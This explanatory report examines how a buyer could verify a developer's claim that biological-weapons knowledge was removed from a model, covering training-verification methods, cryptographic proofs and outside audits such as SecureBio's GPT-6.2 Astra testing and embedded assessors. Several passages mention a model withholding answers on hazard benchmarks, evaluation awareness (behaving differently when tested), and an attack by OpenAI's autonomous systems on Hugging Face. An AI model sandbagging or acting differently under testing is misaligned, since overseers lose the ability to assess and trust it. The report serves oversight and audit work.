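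*M*(*d*, *W*) = average loss on unseen text − loss on *d*.

In an honest transcript, *M* is highest at the checkpoint saved just after the model trained on *d*, and then gradually falls. If the developer made up a checkpoint, the peak is missing or in the wrong place.

Choi and colleagues tested this on the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an older language model. They trained it for 18,000 steps on about 8.8 billion tokens and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. The peaks appeared where they expected. The same pattern appeared in public models with up to a billion parameters and was clearer in the larger ones, though it seemed to weaken near the end of training.

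The tests exposed transcripts that joined two separate training runs and transcripts with invented checkpoints. They also detected when the model had skipped as little as 5% of the declared data in a segment. A verifier that samples 1% of the data can run the new tests with about 1.3% of the computing that training took. Repeating suspicious segments adds to this, by nearly 6% of the training total for each of the 18 segments in the GPT-2 run.

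A developer that falsely claims to have removed hazardous material has trained on more data than it reports. The memorisation test can't detect this because the verifier doesn't have the undeclared text. In one experiment, Choi and colleagues added undeclared text to a single segment, either 50% more text from the same source or 5% more from the code-sharing site GitHub. Both additions made the weights change by a suspicious amount, and repeating the segment confirmed that something was wrong.

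They acknowledge, however, that their defences would miss a modest amount of extra data in a small number of segments. This seriously limits their use for removal claims, since hazardous documents may be only a small part of a training set. A buyer could treat a successful check as evidence of the data's general composition, but not as proof that it contained no material on weapons.

The method also requires the developer to know all of its data before training on it, so it doesn't work for reinforcement learning, where the data comes from the model's own attempts. The method therefore could not have verified Moonshot's statement that the company removed security tasks from reinforcement learning. The verifier needs hardware that can reproduce parts of the run, as well as access to material that most developers keep secret. Choi and colleagues suggest running the checks on isolated computers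 that both sides trust.

### Recording every update

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) assigns most of the work to the developer. Liu and Sharma want to help researchers check one another's results, for example to confirm that a model wasn't trained on its test questions. Their system runs alongside the training program and produces a certificate that anyone can check.

For every update, the system records hashes of the data and short fingerprints of the weights before and after. It also records fingerprints of the optimiser state, which is the set of running values that the training program uses to calculate its next step. The records form a hash chain, and the system signs each one with a single-use key.

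Saving all the weights at every step would take too long. The system instead multiplies each block of weights *θ* by a fixed matrix *Q*, which has fewer columns than the block:

*r* = *θQ*.

It then hashes the much smaller result *r*. Changing just a few weights would almost certainly change *r*. To leave *r* the same, a cheating developer would have to change many weights at once, which makes the change easier to detect by repeating the update.

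After recording each update, the system calculates a random number from the record and repeats the update if the number falls below a threshold. The developer can't predict which updates the system will repeat, and so can't behave honestly only for those.

In the experiments, the system repeated 1% of updates. If this were the only safeguard, the chance that none of *m* undeclared updates would come up for repetition would be

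0.99^*m*,

or about 37% for 100 updates and 5% for 300. Liu and Sharma added, removed and replaced training data in different amounts. The system detected these changes almost every time once they involved as much data as earlier research had found necessary to corrupt a model. A higher rate of repetition would catch smaller changes but slow down the training.

A verifier can use the certificate to check whether a particular text was in the training data. The system hashes every passage of a fixed length, so the verifier can search for part of a document as well as the whole. A match in an inclusion query shows that the developer used the text. The result of an exclusion query, which checks that there is no match, is reliable only if the record is complete, which is why the system needs the fingerprints and random repetitions. Earlier statistical methods could usually provide evidence that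 a text had been used, but not that it had been left out.

What a verifier can check also depends on what the developer has published. Liu and Sharma say that if the developer has published both the training data and the model, the system protects against undeclared data and against false claims that some data was left out. If the developer has published only the weights, they claim protection only against undeclared data, such as test questions. The weights-only case would apply to the laboratory company.

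Liu and Sharma tested models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. At the largest size, training took at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more memory. They measured this over 100 million tokens, a small fraction of what a model that size would normally train on. Kimi K3 has well over a thousand times as many parameters as their largest model. Even so, the low overhead at 2 billion parameters is a considerable advance, because earlier methods were either much slower or poor at detecting added data.

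Liu and Sharma assume that the developer may control the training code, data, memory and storage, but that nobody can break the standard hashes and signatures. The program that signs the records runs on the developer's own machine, with its code scrambled. The assumption most open to doubt is that the developer can't copy, alter or imitate this program.

The paper's security proof relies on a stronger cryptographic method to show that the signing program ran correctly. The implementation uses the scrambled program instead because it is faster, which the paper describes as an engineering trade-off. The proof therefore doesn't fully apply to the version used in the speed tests.

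A developer might also keep restarting training until the system happened to miss the undeclared data. To prevent this, the verifier gives each attempt a single-use number and counts an abandoned run as a failure. The verifier also needs the complete starting weights. If those came from another model, the certificate doesn't cover what that model had already learned.

### Proofs that keep the data secret

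Proof-of-learning and the tests by Choi and colleagues both require the developer to show the verifier some of its data. A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else, so the developer could prove a statement about its data without showing the data to the verifier.

Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, describe how an audit can combine such proofs with commitments. A commitment is a short value that the developer calculates from a dataset *m* and a random number *ρ*:

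*c* = Commit(*m*; *ρ*).

The commitment has to be binding, meaning the developer can't later claim that *c* stood for a different dataset, and hiding, meaning *c* reveals nothing about *m*. An ordinary hash would be less private, because anyone who guessed a file's contents could hash the guess and check for a match, which the random number prevents.

In an audit, the developer commits to its data and its weights, and both sides agree on a check. For a removal claim, the check might be that the data includes no documents from a list. The developer then proves that the committed data passes. ZkAudit, one of the systems in Allen and colleagues' survey, audits committed data and weights.

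A developer that commits to a clean dataset also needs a proof of training, which shows that the model's weights came from that data. Luck and colleagues point out that this proof takes fewer resources for an open-weight model, because the developer doesn't need to hide weights the buyer already has. They also warn that a certificate based on test questions the developer knew in advance may not hold for new questions.

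To prove that it trained the model as claimed, the developer must show that each update was computed correctly from the committed data and the previous weights. *zkDL* (2023) introduced what it describes as the first zero-knowledge proof of deep-learning training. Zero-knowledge proofs handle addition and multiplication well, but neural networks also use other functions, such as one that replaces every negative number with zero. *zkDL* includes a special proof for this function and combines the proofs for different layers and steps instead of handling each layer and step in turn.

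According to Liu and Sharma, *zkDL* takes less than a second to prove one update of a model with 10 million parameters. If the time grew in proportion to the model's size, proving one update of a 7-billion-parameter model could take up to 700 seconds, and proving 100,000 updates at that rate would take more than two years on the same hardware. Liu and Sharma consider such methods usually too slow to be practical. They also cite a 2026 proposal by Peigné, Nguyen and Wang to verify the training of the largest models with dedicated hardware, but describe it as a formal sketch.

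A developer can reduce the work of proving a training run by proving less about it. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) recommends starting with fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights and leaves the base model unchanged. This could show a buyer what data the developer used in fine-tuning, but not in pretraining, which matters more for a claim that the model lacks knowledge of biological weapons. Another approach proves that a committed model reaches a certain result on inputs an auditor chooses, without proving the individual training steps. The work this takes doesn't depend on the length of the training, but the proof is evidence about the model's performance, not its data.

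Other systems prove only a random selection of steps. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) describes two and classifies their verification as probabilistic. It also notes that zero-knowledge proofs of training don't hide the training procedure, because the verifier has to know which procedure it is checking. Many developers consider that procedure a trade secret.

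A developer that removed knowledge from a finished model would need a proof of unlearning instead. *zkUnlearner* (2025) proposes one that addresses the substitutions Thudi and colleagues warned about. A verifiable random function chooses the batches, so the developer can't choose convenient ones. The developer also has to prove how closely the update from each remaining example resembles the update from the removed data, and the system flags any example whose update is too similar.

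Such a proof can show that the developer carried out the unlearning procedure correctly, but not that the procedure works. Three methods failed Deeb and Roger's relearning test, yet a developer could have proved that it applied any of them as intended.

### Secure hardware

Some processors include a trusted execution environment, an isolated area designed so that even the machine's owner can't see or alter what happens inside. According to Allen and colleagues, this environment can issue a certificate that a certain output came from running a certain program on a certain input. For a training run, the input would be the data, the program the training code, and the output the weights. The hardware can keep all three secret from the verifier.

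The processor does the ordinary calculations and certifies the result, so the developer doesn't need a mathematical proof of each one. But the buyer has to trust the manufacturer and assume that nobody has broken the processor's protection. Allen and colleagues say that the security of such hardware comes with "important provisos". *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists secure hardware and dataset commitments among subjects for further research, which suggests that buyers shouldn't expect either as a routine service soon.

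For the methods with published figures for language models or for proofs of training, the largest tests are still small:

| Method | Largest test | Reported cost | What the verifier relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | Full set of tests on 124 million parameters; memorisation pattern on 1 billion | 1.3% of training, plus any repeated segments | Access to the data, code and checkpoints |
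| Liu and Sharma | 2 billion parameters | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory | A signing program on the developer's machine |
| *zkDL* | 10 million parameters | Less than a second per update | Standard cryptographic assumptions |

### From listed documents to a whole subject

If one of these methods worked perfectly on a large model and the developer gave the laboratory company a complete proof, the company could reliably check whether a particular virology paper was in the training data. But the developer said that it had left out material on the whole subject of biological weapons, and checking for individual papers would not by itself verify that.

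A paraphrase or translation of the paper would have a different hash. Shen and colleagues note that overlap has no sharp definition, so the answer to a query about a document depends on how long and how distinctive the text is. A search for keywords or approximate matches would find more related documents but also harmless ones, as O'Brien and colleagues' word list did.

Someone would also have to decide what to search for. Shen and colleagues write that it is very difficult to verify that a developer has reported everything unless the verifier knows which pieces of data to test for. A thorough list of dangerous documents would itself be sensitive.

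An AI system could instead read the data and judge whether each document covers the subject. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that a trusted system work with sensitive data and release only a harmless final result. The paper estimates that such a system would take one to four years to develop. It also warns that a system capable enough for the task might not be trustworthy, and that the system would have to resist manipulation through its input.

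With such a system, a developer could in principle prove that a particular classifier had examined every training document and flagged none as being about weapons. The proof would be only as informative as the classifier. It would be valid even if the classifier helped as little with real documents as the one Anthropic tested did with invented ones.

A model trained on no documents about the subject might still infer some of the hazardous knowledge from harmless material. A model may also learn little from a few hazardous documents that a filter missed. The company would therefore still need to test the model.

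A proof of the whole training run would make those tests easier to interpret. A model may score at chance on WMDP because it lacks the knowledge or because it withholds answers. A verifier who could examine the fine-tuning data and be sure it was complete could look for examples that taught the model to refuse or answer at random. If there were none, a low score would be much better evidence of ignorance.

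The developer has to prepare for this before training starts, because Choi and colleagues' method fixes the data order in advance and Liu and Sharma's records each update as it happens. If the run is already over, the laboratory company can still ask whether its developer kept the original data, the settings and regular checkpoints, which would at least let someone repeat parts of the training.

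## What outside auditors can see on the buyer's behalf

In a third-party audit, an organization other than the developer or buyer examines the model or how the developer made it. Few developers would show their training records to a company that downloaded a model for free, but they might show them to an outside auditor who agrees to keep the records secret and publish only a conclusion. Shareholders similarly rely on an accountant's opinion instead of reading the company's invoices.

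Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons why the company can't publish everything about its safety work. Some of the information could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. Both reasons apply to a filter for hazardous documents. An attacker could use its word list to find subjects to look up, and competitors would learn much of the developer's training recipe from a list of the documents it searched.

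A buyer who relies on an audit trusts the auditor instead of the developer. The audit helps the buyer only if the auditor saw the relevant evidence and could publish its findings.

### What an auditor would need

Casper and colleagues use the term "outside-the-box access" for information about how a developer built a system, including its data, code, methods and internal test results. In their classification, an auditor needs this access to evaluate training data, even with full access to the weights. It also lets an auditor trace a fault in the model to a dataset or a decision by the developer.

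A removal claim raises several questions, and an auditor would need different evidence for each.

| Question | What the auditor would need |
|---|---|
| Did the filter catch the right material? | The word list or classifier, the threshold, and samples of what the filter removed and kept |
| Did the model learn only from the filtered data? | Records that link the data to the weights, covering every stage of training and any earlier model it started from |
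| Is the knowledge absent or suppressed? | A version without refusal training, the fine-tuning data, or permission to retrain the model |
| How much did the removal change? | A version trained without the filter, or the model as it was before unlearning |
| Is this the model that the buyer has? | A hash of the released weights |

For Kimi K3.1 Pro, an auditor would want the security data that Moonshot left out, the version of the model trained with that data, and the pretraining records for Kimi K3.

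Access to the data would not settle the first question by itself, because nobody can read it all. Suppose specialists read 3,000 documents drawn at random from the filtered data and find none about weapons. By the formula for a run of wrong answers, up to 0.1% of the documents could still be hazardous, or 400,000 in a collection of 400 million. The auditor would probably learn more by running a second, independent classifier over the whole collection and reading what it flagged.

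Developers can allow this kind of auditing without handing over copies of the model. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, in which an auditor can run any process on a model but can't copy its weights. They also suggest secure rooms on the developer's premises and legal agreements like those auditors in other industries sign. An open-weight model's weights don't need this protection, but its training data and any unreleased versions still do.

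### SecureBio's assessment of GPT-6.2 Astra

The biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested versions of a closed model that ordinary customers never get. According to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), OpenAI gave SecureBio access on 26 October and received preliminary findings four days later. On 6 November OpenAI supplied updated launch-candidate configurations. SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, and OpenAI released the model on 17 November. The public summary and a full technical report followed on 2 December.

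The variants shared one underlying checkpoint but had different safeguards. Some safeguards were model-level, where the model itself can refuse a request, and others were system-level classifiers. OpenAI also supplied an unreleased "railfree" variant with neither kind of biological safeguard.

SecureBio tested the variants with Advanced Screening Evasion, which measures whether an AI agent can get past the checks companies run on synthetic DNA orders. The table shows how often each variant refused.

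| Variant | Biological classifiers | Requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| First version with classifiers off | Off | 2.1% |
| Updated version with classifiers off | Off | 100% |
| Railfree | Off | 0% |
| Three versions with production safeguards | On | 100% |

The 2.1% was a surprise because earlier OpenAI models had refused every request in this test, even with the classifiers off. In some cases the model replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one and kept helping, which SecureBio thought could still be useful to someone with a harmful sequence. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied the updated version. The classifiers on the production versions had blocked every request.

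A tester with only the production model would have seen nothing wrong. SecureBio found the fault because it could switch off the classifiers and examine the layer of protection behind them. SecureBio points out that this second layer matters because someone might bypass the classifiers and because trusted users may get access without them.

The assessment tested capability and safeguards through knowledge tests, tests of longer tasks, a separate test of refusals, and questioning by SecureBio's virologists. It did not test whether OpenAI had removed hazardous knowledge, and none of the four parts examined the training data.

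The results show that the model has a great deal of relevant knowledge. The first version with classifiers off scored about 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult questions about laboratory work, compared with an expert baseline of 21.6%. That was roughly three points above its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, and it also did slightly better than Astra on a test about human pathogens. It scored lower than Astra on tests of molecular biology and of highly specialised biological knowledge. On the test of getting past DNA screening, the railfree variant scored 69.8%, against 72.8% for the railfree GPT-6 Astra. SecureBio saw mixed changes and no distinct jump in capability.

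SecureBio excluded refused answers from the knowledge scores, so the scores reflect what the model knew when it answered. The four pre-release variants in its chart all scored between about 59% and 62% on the virology test, although their safeguards differed greatly. OpenAI's correction changed how often the model refused, and nothing in the published results suggests that it removed any knowledge.

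The same set-up could help check a removal claim. If the laboratory company's developer gave SecureBio a version without refusal training and it scored at chance, refusals could not explain the low score. SecureBio would still have to verify, or take the developer's word, that this version had the same origin as the released one and that no other training made it withhold answers.

### Assessors inside the companies

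Testing shortly before release leaves little time to examine how a developer made its model. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators continuing access like an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Altman's promise came after details emerged of an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's autonomous systems.

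Anthropic announced in October that it had begun working with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six employees have company equipment and workspace. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced a pilot with METR and three other organisations: Apollo Research, which studies whether models scheme against their developers; Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory that studies model behaviour; and Goodfire, which examines models' internal activity.

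The terms below come from the companies, the assessors and press reports. Those for OpenAI vary between assessors.

| | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Risk assessments, with employee-like access | A separate subject for each assessor, mostly alignment and safeguards |
| Duration | Continuing | Four months for Apollo Research, six weeks for Transluce |
| Right to publish | METR publishes its results, and Anthropic has no veto | Assessors publish their own reports; Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI only uses internally |
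| Redaction | Anthropic can require some redactions | OpenAI can request redaction of confidential information |
| Openness about limits | METR can disclose that Anthropic made redactions and whether its findings depended on them | Apollo Research and Transluce can explain how restrictions affected their conclusions |

*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that there is no veto. Anthropic gives METR more access and broader rights to publish than its other evaluators, which include SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

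Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's conditions in the most detail. OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides whether to grant requests for further access. Transluce will publish its requests and which ones OpenAI declined. It can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee also receives the complete, unredacted findings.

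Under an unusual rule, Apollo Research can't publish information from discussions with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, according to an Apollo announcement quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Apollo can disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something. Apollo's terms also bar OpenAI from requesting a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable.

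Critics think OpenAI's pilot falls well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access is very narrow, that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees it has not approved in advance. Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot and the choice of assessors but agrees that it falls well short of the promise.

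For a removal claim, what an assessment covers matters more than whether the assessor can read Slack. OpenAI says the first assessments focus on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use, so a hazard filter is outside their main purpose. The pilot still sets a useful precedent because it may give assessors much the same material that an audit of a filter would need. OpenAI says it may show an assessor material including training data, source code and model checkpoints, and Apollo Research is to receive relevant training data.

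### Whose models the rules reach

Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. On 3 December the companies and the administration's AI task force set a 31 December deadline for hiring outside auditors. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports January dates for control standards and board reviews.

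The accord covers some developers of open-weight models, including OpenAI, which released gpt-oss, and Google, which released Gemma. But Moonshot and Amazon, which made the leading open-weight models, did not sign. A signatory's auditor might also concentrate on the company's newest closed models and never examine an open one from the year before. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a report by the news site Semafor that calls the accord nonbinding, so a company can miss the deadline without breaking the law.

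The law firm Morrison Foerster reports in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) that Illinois's SB 315, signed in July, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. California's SB 53 counts a frontier developer as large if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million. If Illinois uses a similar threshold, its law won't cover smaller developers, however many people download their models. The law could cover a large foreign developer, but Illinois might struggle to enforce an audit if the company has no American office.

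The code of practice for the European Union's AI Act commits signatories to use qualified independent evaluators for models with systemic risk, except when the model is at least as safe as one already assessed or the developer has searched for a suitable evaluator and found none. The first list of signatories, in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI but no Chinese developer. A company that hasn't signed must still evaluate any systemic-risk model it offers in the EU, but the Act doesn't require it to use outside evaluators.

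The Act also lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and request access that includes source code. A developer that refuses risks a fine. Of the three rules, only this one could let a public body send its own examiner to a foreign developer that had made no promises. But the Office must first decide that a model is worth evaluating, and an individual buyer can't order an evaluation.

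These audit requirements would probably not apply to a small developer that fine-tunes someone else's open model and uploads the result. The laboratory company's model may well come from a developer like that.

None of the rules requires auditors to examine removal claims. An auditor checking a company's general safety procedures might confirm that it has a filtering policy without testing whether the filter worked. A buyer who reads that a developer has "passed an audit" therefore needs to know what the auditor examined.

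### Levels of assurance

An audit can be anything from a few days of questioning a model to months of work with its training records. Casper and colleagues conclude that readers can't interpret an audit properly unless they know the auditor's access and methods. They cite earlier research that found audits of algorithms limited in scope, independence, access, professionalism, and public disclosure of methods and results.

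Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) to promote outside audits of leading developers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which he wrote with colleagues, proposes four AI Assurance Levels. The lowest is a time-limited audit similar to the outside testing that developers already commission. At the highest level, verification is continuous and designed to withstand deliberate deception by the developer and to be strong enough to support an international treaty.

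The levels describe how confident a reader can be in an audit, which would help buyers compare audits. SecureBio's assessment took 18 days from first access to final report and seems closest to the lowest level, although its access to model variants without safeguards goes beyond ordinary black-box testing. Verifying a claim that hazardous knowledge was removed probably requires a higher level. The developer controls the evidence, so an auditor who accepts the training records without checking them could confirm a false claim in good faith.

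A simpler proposal, the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard for transparent independent assessments, covers the conditions under which assessors work. SecureBio's full report compares its work on GPT-6.2 Astra with the standard, and Transluce plans to use the standard to document the conditions at OpenAI. Readers of such a report can learn what the assessor was free to do, but the standard doesn't cover how likely the assessor is to have missed something.

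Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of auditing is premature, because AI companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone can cleanly verify or disprove. Cotra is writing about the risk that people lose control of AI, which researchers have no settled way to measure. But an auditor can check a claim that hazardous knowledge has been removed from a model, if the claim is specific enough.

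### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR can't be a meaningful check because it has too few staff, too many ties to the company, and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. The essay quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges writes that METR would probably have to withdraw under the standards for accountants.

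Anthropic's published criteria partly address conflicts of interest. An evaluator shouldn't hold shares in the company or depend on it financially. Transluce goes further in its pilot at OpenAI by accepting no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs and provides equipment and workspace.

An evaluator that turns down a developer's money may still have reason to please the developer if its reputation depends on early access to the best models. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank supervisor's authority comes from law, and a bank can't end the arrangement after a bad report. Gyges is right on that point. The annual audits in Illinois should make it harder for a company to avoid examination altogether, but a developer that can choose its auditor can still look for a lenient one.

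A buyer could pay for an audit, so that the auditor works for the buyer rather than the developer. The auditor would still need the developer's permission to see the training data, and only a large customer is likely to get that permission written into a contract.

### Which version the auditor examined

OpenAI has let outsiders evaluate early checkpoints since the launch of GPT-4, but an early checkpoint can differ from the model that customers get. The updated version of GPT-6.2 Astra differed enough that SecureBio's preliminary findings would have misled anyone who relied on them about how it behaved.

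Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) objects that outsiders often see only the final checkpoint. Some dangers arise while a company uses a model internally, long before release, and many depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model. Apollo also points to evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it. A model that behaves differently during tests could give a misleading result no matter how carefully the auditor chose the questions.

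To check a removal claim, the auditor has to examine both the training process, to find out what the developer removed, and the final weights, to find out what hazardous knowledge remains. The buyer of an open-weight model can use a published hash to check whether the auditor tested the same file, but a customer who rents a closed model must accept the developer's word that it serves the version the auditor approved. If the laboratory company later fine-tunes its model, the audit is still evidence about the pretraining data, but its test results may no longer apply.

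### What the auditor can't publish

Confidential evidence can change an auditor's mind. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report using material that Anthropic had not published, and judged that it would probably have disagreed with the report's argument based on the report's evidence alone. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version, and published both its original and updated reviews. Outsiders could therefore see that the first published argument was incomplete, which they might not have discovered without an auditor.

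Confidentiality can also leave readers with an auditor's conclusions but little of the evidence behind them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR disclosed the redactions at the top of its report and listed important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss.

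A committee of the British House of Commons asked Anthropic to explain. In a letter of 4 December, White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, declined to give the committee the unredacted report. White accepted that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work and called this a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

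An auditor of a removal claim might need to publish less confidential detail than METR did. Without printing any dangerous documents, it could report that it searched all the pretraining data, what share of the hazardous documents in a test sample the filter caught, and how the model scored afterwards. A developer might still object to publishing some figures, such as the size of its training data, and the buyer should then expect the auditor to explain whether its conclusion depends on them.

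### Who is qualified

The same few organisations work with several developers. METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI. SecureBio evaluates both companies' models, helped build the WMDP benchmark and helped run some of the biology tests on gpt-oss. SecureBio therefore has rare experience, but a weakness in its methods could affect several developers' results at once, and it might be slow to notice a gap in WMDP because it helped design it.

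Auditing a hazard filter requires an unusual mix of people, some who know enough virology to recognise a dangerous document and others who can search trillions of tokens. They also need permission to handle the material and enough time to do the audit properly. By comparison, Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI for four months to work on a different question that is already difficult.

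Developers are beginning to seek auditors outside the specialist nonprofits. Anthropic has brought in Accenture, which has far more staff than those nonprofits, and says it is in early discussions with other organisations, including Hugging Face. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, cautioned that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, EconoTimes reports. A large consulting firm can supply people quickly, but it may have to hire or train biologists.

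Government institutes have more of the necessary staff and legal powers, but they choose their own priorities. The joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3, for example, covered only hacking. Because there are so few qualified auditors, they are likely to focus mostly on the largest developers. The laboratory company could ask its developer whether any outside body had examined the filter and, if so, which records that body saw and which file it tested. A small developer would probably have to say that none had.
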